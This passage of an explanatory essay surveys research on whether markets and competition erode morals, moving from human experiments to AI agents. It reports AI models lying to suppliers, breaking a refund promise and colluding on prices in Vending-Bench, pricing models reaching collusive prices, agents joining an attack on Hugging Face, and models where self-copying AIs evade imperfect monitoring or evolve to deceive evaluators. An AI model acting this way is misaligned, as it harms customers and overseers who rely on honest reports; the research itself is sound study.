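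Falk and Szech answered that a deal needs two willing people, so if only 46% of people were willing, about 21% of the mice should have died (0.46 × 0.46). Breyer and Weimann replied that one willing person can be enough, because someone who would settle for 4 euros can offer 16 to a partner who would refuse 10. Breyer and Weimann are right that 21% is too low, but the size of the error depends on how many people would settle for so little.

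A later experiment explained most of the gap. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone did so once, while the people who bargained did so ten times. They had students in Zurich either decide alone or bargain, and do so either once or ten times. If participants took money, up to 20 Swiss francs, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows the percentage willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

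| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining | 42% | 75% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But bargaining made no difference in a single round, and the difference over ten rounds was small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the rise over ten rounds comes from how Bartling and colleagues counted willingness. Like Falk and Szech, they classified each person by the lowest price that person accepted in any round, so someone who accepted once and refused nine times counted as willing. When they used each person's median price instead, 57% counted as willing, both among people who decided alone and among people who bargained, which is still higher than in a single round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel free to behave worse in another. Each of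 the ten decisions also had only a one-in-ten chance of taking effect, which may have made it easier to take the money.

In the Zurich experiment, the share of people willing to take the money stayed roughly the same from the first round to the tenth. It should have risen if bargaining had been weakening people's morals.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

The mouse experiment and its successors each used one design, and another design might have given a different result. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 of the selected teams delivered a working experiment. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the competitive or non-competitive version of one of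 the 45 experiments.

The designs varied a lot. In one, people earned 10 pence for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, and in the competitive version they got another 70 pence if they claimed more than a rival. In another, the best of 25 players at a dull computer task won 10 pounds, and then each player decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, people behaved slightly worse under competition. The effect was −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027) in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had competed would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100. The gap in the mouse experiment is about 0.6 on the same scale, roughly seven times as large.

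Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues coded whether each design measured cheating, charity or generosity, whether the winner got money, and whether bad behaviour helped a player win. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation between designs. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

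The best available evidence on people comes from these 45 experiments, which suggest that brief competition does little to make people behave worse. But many of the experiments were contests without buyers, sellers or prices, and all of them were short, so they can't show how someone is affected by thirty years in a sales department.

### Fairness in fifteen societies

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) studied lifelong exposure to trade instead. They visited 15 populations and measured each community's reliance on markets by the share of calories that households bought. That share ranged from zero among Hadza foragers in Tanzania to 100% in a Missouri town.

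In one study, 2,148 people played games for real money with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one player divides a day's wages between themselves and a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In a third game, an onlooker could pay to punish a low offer. When one community bought 20 percentage points more of its food than another, its players offered strangers about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money. In the dictator game, this amounts to a difference of about 17 points between communities that buy none of their food and those that buy all of it, which is large given that average offers ranged from 26% to 47%.

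This supports Montesquieu more than Marx, although Henrich and colleagues could not choose which societies had markets. Communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade. People who often exchange cash with strangers may also have applied the rules of trade to a game played with strangers for cash, without being fairer to their neighbours. There were also exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who bought only 1% of their food but made fairly high offers.

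### How language models play the same games

Language models usually play economic games more generously than people do. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play a set of games that included the dictator game. ChatGPT acted roughly as if it were maximising the average of its own payoff and its partner's.

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe a more detailed study of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model played ultimatum games, prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, and trust games, in which one player hands over money that grows and the other decides how much to give back. The researchers repeated 18 scenarios in 50 sessions and changed the payoffs between scenarios. They then looked for the preferences that best explained the model's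 choices, using a formula close to this one:

satisfaction = own payoff − envy × (how far behind) − guilt × (how far ahead)

The study estimated GPT-4o's guilt at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Suppose one player has 10 dollars and the other has none. Giving away a dollar costs the first player a dollar but narrows the gap by two. At GPT-4o's level of guilt, narrowing the gap is worth 1.34 dollars to the player, who therefore keeps giving until the two are equal, while at the human level it is worth only 48 cents, so the player keeps everything. The model's envy was 0.18, close to the human 0.16. The study also measured how much weight players give to what would happen if everyone acted as they do, an idea drawn from Immanuel Kant. People gave this some weight (0.10), and GPT-4o gave it almost none.

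The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's choices is a habit of picking whichever option sounded cooperative, rather than a strong sense of guilt. Its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, whereas even people who care about fairness give less when giving costs more. GPT-4o's choices also had little connection with what it expected the other player to do. Chen and colleagues call such assistants "nice but naïve" and say other leading models behaved similarly.

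Telling the model to be purely selfish changed its average behaviour only modestly. Training it on a few hundred examples of a self-interested player's choices, each with its reasoning, was more effective and produced a model that consistently pursued its own payoff. Similar examples based on Kant's rule produced one whose choices also reflected what would happen if everybody did the same. Outside the games, the Kantian model's score for resisting attempts to talk it into breaking its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, though it made up facts as often as before. So a developer can make a model self-interested with little training data, and dispositions learned in games can carry over to other tasks. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to be self-interested, and the model OpenAI was selling to the public didn't have this disposition.

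### Prices set by software

Cooperation between competitors can hurt other people, such as their customers. Suppose two kiosks sell juice to 100 customers a day. Each bottle costs the kiosk 1 dollar, and nobody will pay more than 3. If both charge 3 dollars, they share the customers and earn 100 dollars each. A kiosk that cuts its price to 2.90 gets all the customers and earns 190 dollars. But its rival can match the cut the next day, and after a few more cuts neither earns much. If both expect this, they may keep their prices at 3 dollars without ever discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law in most countries punishes agreements to fix prices, so it may not cover the kiosks, which never made one.

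Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that very simple pricing programs can learn to collude. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the best record and sometimes tried another. After a great many rounds, the programs charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both prices rose again over the next few rounds.

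These programs were not trained on any writing about business, so they could not have learned greed from people. Their behavior came from a reward for profit, a memory of the last prices, and hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market where nothing else changed, so it might not occur in a real market. But in a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported signs of it at German petrol stations. Stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software raised their profit margins, but only if they had competitors. In areas with just two or three stations, margins rose only after all of them had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, which makes the finding less certain.

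Language models don't need long practice in a market to price above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues told models to set prices to maximise long-run profit, and the prices settled above that level. Prices were higher when the researchers warned the models not to undermine profitability, and lower when they mentioned that undercutting a rival sells more.

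Chen and colleagues describe a similar test of the three versions of GPT-4o. When told not to undermine profits, the ordinary version cooperated with its rival, and prices gradually rose to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. The self-interested version stopped at the monopoly price. The Kantian version resisted stable collusion, and when the researchers encouraged it to explore, it moved towards competitive prices.

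A price above the monopoly level earns the seller less than the monopoly price would, so greed can't explain the ordinary version's behavior. It was cooperating with the only other player, and customers paid higher prices as a result. For Reading 3, this is a small example of a market harming people although neither system in it is selfish. It also means that a developer can't prevent high prices merely by making its models more cooperative.

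### Running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending business for a year. The models order stock by email, set prices and handle complaints, and are scored on their final bank balance. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat every earlier model, partly by cheating. The model promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to send the money. It also lied to suppliers to get better prices. When several models ran competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to agree on common prices, which could send human managers to prison in some countries.

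But Andon Labs had instructed Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. A model that follows this instruction literally is aligned with whoever wrote it, however badly it treats customers. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, where a broken promise harms nobody, so its behaviour there doesn't necessarily show how it would treat real customers.

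An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items. Claude also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and the shop lost money. The two cases don't show that models have become greedier, because the model, the wording of the instructions and the customers all changed. A more capable model is also better at making money by any method, including dishonest ones.

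### Agents that did tedious work

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works for customers. A year of hard bargaining therefore can't change the model as it might change a person, unless the developer uses the logs for further training or the agent saves notes and reads them later.

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment in which researchers told AI agents that each was "Worker C" in a team of four, with the job of summarising a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. For half of the agents, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied how the team's pay was divided, how polite the manager was, and whether poor workers risked being shut down and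 replaced. The agents then answered a survey about politics on a scale from 1 to 7.

Agents whose manager kept rejecting their work were more inclined to doubt the legitimacy of the system, and especially to agree that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was about 2 to 5% of the scale, or at most a third of a point. For Sonnet this is a medium to large effect (a Cohen's d of −0.6) because its answers varied little between sessions. Sonnet also became more favourable to trade unions, redistribution, and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.

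That last view is the nearest thing to self-interest in the results. But pay and treatment made no big difference to the agents' attitudes, even though some agents were paid less than their colleagues because of a coin toss. A worker who cared about its own earnings would presumably have minded. Their attitudes also moved away from what an employer would reward. After unpleasant work, the agents complained about the market's values, as people do, instead of adopting them.

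In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves that would work elsewhere. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the work. New agents read them and then got the easy version of the job. Those whose notes came from agents who had done the tedious version still gave more radical answers on average. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to look for a way to appeal and, if there was none, to "simply execute the task as given".

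Free Systems treats these attitudes as a kind of role-play, in which the model continues a story about a mistreated worker that it learned from human writing. Some agents also wrote things that showed they knew they were in a study. The researchers measured only opinions, and they next want to find out whether such agents shirk or sabotage their work. Another useful test would be to give a new agent a human clerk's diary of an equally tedious day. If its answers shifted just as much, the cause would be the text it had read rather than its own history.

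### Order, habit or disposition

An AI agent may behave selfishly in a market for at least three reasons. Somebody may have told it to maximise profit. The situation may resemble the human stories and business emails it learned from, so it behaves as people do in them. Or it may have a lasting disposition to pursue its own gain, which is Reading 2. Any of these can lead an agent to break a promise, but the three explanations predict different results when researchers change the conditions.

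| What researchers change | Obeying an order | Habit from human text | Lasting disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the instruction to maximise profit | The behaviour stops | It continues if the scene still feels like hard business | It continues |
| Change the stakes but keep the story | It follows whatever raises the assigned score | It hardly changes | It grows with what the agent itself can gain |
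| Give an unrelated task, with no notes from before | It is gone | It is gone, unless the new scene invites it | It is still there |

The explanations can overlap. A model might learn greed from human text so thoroughly that it acts greedily in every setting, and its greed would then be a disposition.

Few studies have made all of these changes. The vending results come from a single instruction, so we can't tell whether they reflect obedience or something else. Rerunning the same year with "make a profit, but keep your promises" would cost very little and be informative. Fish and colleagues did change the instructions, and prices moved, which suggests that obedience explains at least part of the effect. The same is true of the flight-booking assistants that stopped favouring a sponsor once the user asked for a neutral table.

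The study of GPT-4o comes closest to including a full set of checks. The researchers gave the model selfish and Kantian roles, changed the payoffs, and tested the trained versions on tasks outside their training. The ordinary model barely reacted to the payoffs, which suggests that its generosity was a habit. Relabelling the options, as researchers did in the race game, is another useful check.

Chen and colleagues warn that a company could cheat on such tests by adding software that recognises the famous games and plays them fairly. A model might do something similar without being designed to, because it was trained on many textbook accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers propose presenting the same payoffs in unfamiliar stories and checking whether the model responds sensibly when the numbers change. Playing fairly whatever the stakes is a sign that the model has recognised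 the game.

The most useful experiment for Reading 2 would train one copy of a model on the profits of a simulated business and another copy on something with no money in it. Researchers would then give both copies ordinary tasks that don't mention profit and count how often each one lied, hid its mistakes or took more than its share. El and Zou did only the training part in "Moloch's Bargain". The result of the full experiment isn't obvious. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained only to write insecure code also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

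## Selection among AI systems that are copied or help build their successors

A population of AI systems can become more selfish even if no individual system changes, as long as the selfish ones leave more copies. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for this kind of selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds spread faster than others. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that AI systems meet all three. Alchian made a similar argument in which companies, rather than AI systems, survive or disappear.

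### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, set out the full argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He predicts that companies that make the best use of AI will beat the others, so companies will have to rely on it more and more. He also predicts that the AI systems with the most successful features will leave the most copies. Individuals in nature often cooperate, but Hendrycks holds that the strategically selfish ones spread best, and he expects the same of AI. He compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas today, which may die out because their needs conflict with human goals, even though most people don't want to harm them.

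"Selfish" here describes an effect and doesn't require a motive. A virus that hides from the immune system has no motives, but it spreads and harms its host. Hendrycks's argument therefore needs a reason why such traits would spread among AI systems. A lion's behaviour helps its cubs survive, but developers and customers choose which AI systems get copied. If customers preferred honest assistants and could recognise them, selection would favour honesty. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if self-serving traits make a system more likely to be chosen, or if AI systems come to control the copying themselves.

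### A market that selected for wrong answers

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on populations of 20 AI agents, with each run lasting 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. An agent that ran out of money left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite that agent's instructions with some variation. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the instructions knew how the market paid.

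One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market charged one unit for each token an agent wrote and nothing for mistakes. Its agents came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model multiplies large numbers badly unless it writes out the steps. One set of surviving instructions began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

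In a third version, the researchers removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may make instructions more thorough. If so, the fall to 10% is more striking because it happened despite that tendency, and some of the rise to 94% may have come from rewriting rather than selection.

No agent in this experiment pursued its own interest, so the result doesn't support Reading 2. The bad answers arose because the market paid for them in full. Customers who check their answers would soon stop paying for bad ones, so the experiment is more relevant to work that customers can't check. In that work, pressure to cut the cost of an answer could also lower its quality.

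### An economy of machines that copy themselves

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes asked whether market prices could stop AI systems that favour their own copying. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. It works as follows, here with invented numbers:

1. The country has 100 units of electricity a year, and each machine wears out after a year.
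2. A machine that gets one unit of electricity makes two units of output. A machine that gets a third of a unit makes one.
3. The machine's software decides how much of the output becomes new machines, which all carry an exact copy of that software. The rest becomes consumer goods.
4. Firms buy machines and electricity at market prices and sell what the machines make. They can unplug a machine, but they can't change its software.

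In the best arrangement, 100 machines each make one replacement and one unit of consumer goods, so people consume 100 units a year. If a copying error produces a greedy machine, which makes one and a half copies of itself and only half a unit of consumer goods, the outcome depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, greedy and honest machines can sell at different prices. Suppose buyers pay nothing for greedy ones. A firm that ran a greedy machine would earn half a unit from consumer goods and spend a whole unit on electricity, so it would do better to unplug the machine. Greedy machines would then leave no copies, and the efficient outcome would be stable. But Ely and Szentes prove only that prices can work this way. If buyers paid the same for every machine, a firm would earn as much from a greedy machine as from an honest one, and greedy machines would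 spread even though everyone could recognise them.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, both kinds sell at one price and get the same electricity. An honest machine leaves one descendant a year and a greedy one leaves one and a half, so while greedy machines are rare, one has about 58 descendants after ten years. The only stable outcome is an economy of 300 machines, each using a third of a unit of electricity to make one copy of itself, and people consume nothing. Machines and electricity are free because nobody can use them to make anything people want. An honest machine wouldn't help by then, because it would also need all its output to replace itself.

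The first welfare theorem fails here because it assumes that buyers know what they are buying.

### Why nearly perfect monitoring may not be enough

Real buyers would know only some things about a machine. In Ely and Szentes's third case, buyers see a measurement, with some error, of how many copies the machine's maker produced. They find that however small the error is, the only stable outcome is again the one in which people consume nothing.

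Suppose the measurement can be wrong by at most a. An honest machine makes one copy, so its readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a, and buyers treat every machine with a reading in that range as honest. A greedy machine makes h copies, where h is slightly more than 1. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for it, which is that all its copies are destroyed whenever the reading is above 1 + a. On average it still leaves at least this many usable copies:

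h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(x) is the probability that the error is x or less. At h = 1 the formula gives exactly 1, the same as for an honest machine. Equation 9 in the paper shows how the number changes as h increases:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

The first term is the gain from making more copies. The second is the loss from being caught, where g measures how common errors of that size are. When h is close to 1, a greedy machine gets caught only if the error is almost as large as possible. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero at the maximum size, so this hardly ever happens. The first term is then close to 1 and the second close to 0, so a slightly greedy machine spreads faster than an honest one.

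A toy formula, which is not from the paper, makes the trade-off easier to see. Let d be the extra copies that a machine makes, and suppose its net growth compared with an honest machine is

d − 20d²

A machine with d = 0.02 gains 0.012 each generation, because the advantage is 0.02 and the penalty is only 0.008. A machine with d = 0.10 loses 0.10, because its penalty is 0.20. Halving d halves the advantage but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always produces a net gain. Better monitoring makes the penalty larger. With a penalty of 2,000d², a machine with d = 0.02 would quickly disappear, but one with d = 0.0002 would still gain 0.00012.

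Better monitoring does slow the spread of greedy machines, an effect the theorem doesn't measure. With a penalty of 20d², the most successful greedy machine doubles its numbers relative to honest ones in about 56 generations. With a penalty of 2,000d², it takes about 5,500 generations. That is about 5,500 years if a generation lasts a year, but less than eight months if it lasts an hour.

### How much depends on the assumptions

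The claim that any imperfection is fatal depends on the kind of error, so it is less general than it sounds. Suppose all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely. A machine that makes 2% more copies than an honest one will then produce a reading that an honest machine could not 10% of the time. If buyers scrap every machine with such a reading, the machine that makes extra copies leaves 1.02 × 0.9, or about 0.92, usable copies for each one an honest machine leaves, and its type dies out. Ely and Szentes instead assume smooth errors, which are perhaps more realistic.

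Exact self-copying matters even more. In the model, every descendant inherits the full greed of its ancestor, and nobody can repair the software. A present-day AI system that helps build its successor may write code, produce training examples or grade answers, but people choose the training method and can go back to an older version. The system's quirks may or may not carry over to its successor.

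If owners could reinstall the original software on a few randomly chosen machines each generation, they could keep greedy machines rare without identifying them. In the toy formula with a penalty of 20d², no greedy machine gains more than 0.0125, so reinstalling the software on 1.3% of machines would be enough. This works where prices fail because it is as strong against small deviations as against large ones. However, the owners need a copy of the software that they know to be honest, and they may not have one if nobody understands the software well.

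The model also leaves out every correction other than prices. It has no inspectors, courts or recalls, and consumers do nothing except buy. Real people would presumably shut the machines down long before they had nothing left to eat, but they might lose a lot first if each step was too small to notice.

A coding agent that favours designs needing 2% more calls to its own underlying model would be a closer present-day case. The extra revenue could pay for a successor with the same habit. But the customer pays for the extra calls and can switch to a cheaper rival. A firm in Ely and Szentes's economy has no such reason to object to extra copies, because it can sell them at full price. The market therefore disciplines a self-promoting habit in AI only if buyers can see the habit and lose money by it.

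### Can AI agents police one another?

In Ely and Szentes's model, people still control the electricity supply. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes that people have lost all control of production and asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned with human welfare. The agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. Farms pair up each round and make beer if both partners agree to trade. Each farm sends some of its beer to people and uses the rest to compete for farms that have failed, so the more it sends to people, the more slowly it spreads.

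Each farm follows a constitution, a short list of written principles that new farms inherit from the farm that took them over. Before trading, a farm can read its partner's constitution. Chassang compares several kinds:

- Altruists share their beer and trade with anyone. A selfish newcomer keeps all its beer, so it spreads faster and replaces them.
- Enforcers share, and refuse to trade with farms that don't. But a farm that shares and trades with everybody pays no penalty for being lax. Such farms can build up until selfish ones find enough partners.
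- Norm enforcers also refuse farms that lack a rule like their own. Anyone who weakens the constitution in any way loses its partners, so a population of norm enforcers can resist any rare newcomer.

Norm enforcers are still vulnerable if newcomers keep arriving. Suppose norm enforcers send half their beer to people, and each kind of farm can trade only with its own kind. If a third of the farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a partner a third of the time and keeps all the beer. A norm enforcer finds a partner two thirds of the time and keeps half, so both keep the same amount on average. If more than a third are selfish, the selfish farms grow faster. Norm enforcers therefore need to stay above two thirds of the population, and their share will eventually fall below that by chance. With ten farms and very rare mutations, Chassang's formula implies that norm enforcers would be in the majority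 only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

Chassang's solution is a pragmatic norm enforcer. When its own kind is in a large majority, it shares its beer and refuses outsiders. Otherwise it behaves like a selfish farm. With suitable thresholds and very rare mutations, pragmatists who share make up the entire population at least half the time. But a pragmatist in the minority sends people nothing, and nobody could tell it from a selfish farm by its behavior.

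Chassang also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna play the game, with 100 farms over 100 rounds and ten runs for each constitution. Each constitution's sharing principle started at half the beer, although the pragmatists would share only 30% if their partner didn't commit to sharing. The table shows the average totals.

| Starting constitution | Beer made | Beer sent to people | Share sent to people | Trades accepted |
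|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent people a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but refused so many trades that people got hardly any more beer. Pragmatists did best, though the evidence that they beat both kinds of enforcer is borderline (p-values of about 5%). None of the constitutions kept its original level of sharing. Under the first three, farms sent people only about 6% of their beer in the last 20 rounds.

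Competition may not explain all of this decline. In each round, the simulation had a one-in-four chance of writing a new principle into one of the ten possible places in each farm's constitution. At that rate, a particular principle has about an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds even without competition, unless a later revision restores it. Chassang used high rates to keep down the cost of the simulations. A version with random survival, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran, would show how much of the decline comes from selection.

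All four constitutions went through the same rewriting, so the differences between them are better evidence that trading rules help. But the longer constitutions also mentioned sharing in more than one principle, which may be part of why they lasted longer.

Chassang sees the attack on Hugging Face as a real case of inheritance through text. The agents passed ideas on through a shared message board, though the official reports don't suggest that they made full copies of themselves. Later agents accepted an earlier one's mistaken belief about how the evaluation worked, and one of them then organised hundreds of others. Another agent called the break-in "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. A bad idea can therefore spread through a group of agents without any change to the underlying model.

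### Systems that design their successors

Genetic mutations are small and random, but an AI system that designs its successor could change almost everything at once. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore models AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors, and people decide how much computing power each program gets. That amount is the program's fitness, because it determines how many of its successors run.

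A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose one program gets three successors, but every later program in its line gets only one. Another gets one successor, but every later program in its line gets two. After ten generations, the first line has 3 programs and the second has 512. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent, which is 1 for the first line and 2 for the second.

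Fitness needn't rise over time in this model, because programs may design successors worse than themselves. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has a limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which only makes copies of itself. Locked copies preserve a good design if later designs turn out worse.

However, fitness differs from usefulness to people. Suppose a program can gain up to 10 units of computing power by being useful and up to 3 more by deceiving the people who evaluate it. If the rewards add up and programs inherit the two traits independently, selection pushes both traits to the maximum. Programs that gain 13 units multiply 30% faster in each generation than honest ones that gain 10. The locked copies that preserve useful designs also preserve skilled deceivers.

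This result assumes that deception earns programs more computing power. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut off their computing power, selection would favour honesty under the same mathematics. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still evolve ways to cheat the tests. His model also leaves out communication between programs, the merging of their code, and how programs and people might change strategy in response to each other.

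### Breeding for tameness

In Harris's model, people do the selecting, much as breeders do with animals. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this comparison. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection. But they point out that the people choosing among AI systems have foresight and may want systems that are docile, obedient and unaggressive. The more people plan and direct the process, the less it resembles the blind competition that made animals selfish, so Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would favour selfish AI even in a ruthless market.

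Selection for tameness can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest silver foxes. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the pups sought out people and behaved much like dogs. Belyaev could see which foxes were tame because the others had no reason to pretend to be. Harris's deceptive programs are a harder case, since a breeder who judges by appearances would choose the ones that only seem tame.

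The breeder also has to want tameness. Boudry notes in Human Progress that people have bred some animals to be aggressive. A guard dog is tame towards its owner and dangerous to strangers, and the buyer of an AI agent for debt collection might want something similar. Such an agent would be aligned with its buyer but not with the debtors, as in Reading 1.

Breeders can also produce aggression unintentionally. Selecting individual hens for how many eggs they lay can favour birds that bully their cage-mates. In an experiment published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole groups of hens that did well together, and yearly deaths in the crowded cages fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. A company that keeps whichever AI sales agents bring in the most money might likewise end up with agents that take customers from one another, so selecting the best-performing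 team would be safer.

### When people stop being the breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if superintelligent AI systems go feral, reproducing without human supervision. Such systems, they argue, could become a grave danger. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could evolve much faster than living things because it could pass on improvements it had acquired or designed. The three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete".

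Both sides therefore agree that uncontrolled reproduction is dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents by taking one from an archive, having a language model write a new version, and testing the result. The agents also get better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that human designers set all the benchmarks and therefore the selection pressures. He is right that humans do the selecting, but Pilgrim and colleagues also set the rules of their markets, and one of those markets still produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten.

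In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. The principle is a good reason to record which systems can copy themselves, since that would cost little. It is a weaker reason for complete central control over AI reproduction, which would be expensive and give whoever held it a great deal of power.

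People could also lose control over selection without any AI system escaping. Suppose a developer produces 10,000 candidate models a week. Its staff can't examine them all, so another AI model scores them, and the ten with the highest scores go forward. The company still owns the computers and can stop the process, but the model's scores determine which traits spread. Competition could push companies to do this, because a developer that waited for people to check every candidate would move more slowly.

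Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. Two useful measurements would be the share of new copies a person has approved and the time it takes to find and remove an unapproved copy.

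## When competition corrects misaligned AI

Competition causes most of the trouble in the arguments so far, but it can also limit the damage that a misaligned AI system does. A doctor who suspects that an AI model favours its sponsor's drugs can ask a rival's model, whose sponsor wants her to prescribe something else. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user who can turn to several misaligned models may do nearly as well as she would with one perfectly aligned model, provided that the models' biases offset one another. This is probably the strongest formal argument that markets could help with alignment.

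### How opposed biases cancel

In the theoretical model, each provider knows something useful that the user doesn't, and also cares about what she does. Each provider commits to a way of answering her, much as a company does when it releases a finished model. The user sees how each provider's model behaves, asks her questions and chooses an action. Collina and colleagues study the equilibria, in which no provider gains by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

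Their condition is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences comes close to the user's own. For every action a and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is what the action is worth to the user, and U₁, U₂ and so on are what it is worth to each provider, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. The constant c shifts every rating by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best. The error ε is the largest gap that remains under the best choice of weights.

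Suppose the maker of drug B sponsors provider 1, and the maker of drug A sponsors provider 2. For a particular patient, the drugs are worth the following:

| | To the patient | To provider 1 | To provider 2 | Average of the providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both providers are wrong about both drugs by 0.2, yet their average matches the patient's interests exactly, so ε is zero.

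The doctor doesn't need to know that this average exists. Suppose she is about to prescribe B because neither model has told her that A suits this patient better. If she switched to A, the patient would gain 0.1, provider 1 would lose 0.3 and provider 2 would gain 0.5. The average of the providers' changes is 0.1, the same as the patient's gain. The two are always equal when the patient's ratings are an average of the providers' ratings. So whenever better advice would help the patient, at least one provider also gains by giving it, and the doctor can't be stuck with bad advice in equilibrium.

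Good advice can be an equilibrium even without the condition. If two providers both tell the doctor everything, neither can mislead her by changing its own model, because she still hears the truth from the other. The condition guarantees that there are no bad equilibria.

### Three versions of the guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three theorems, which make different demands on the user and on what she can learn:

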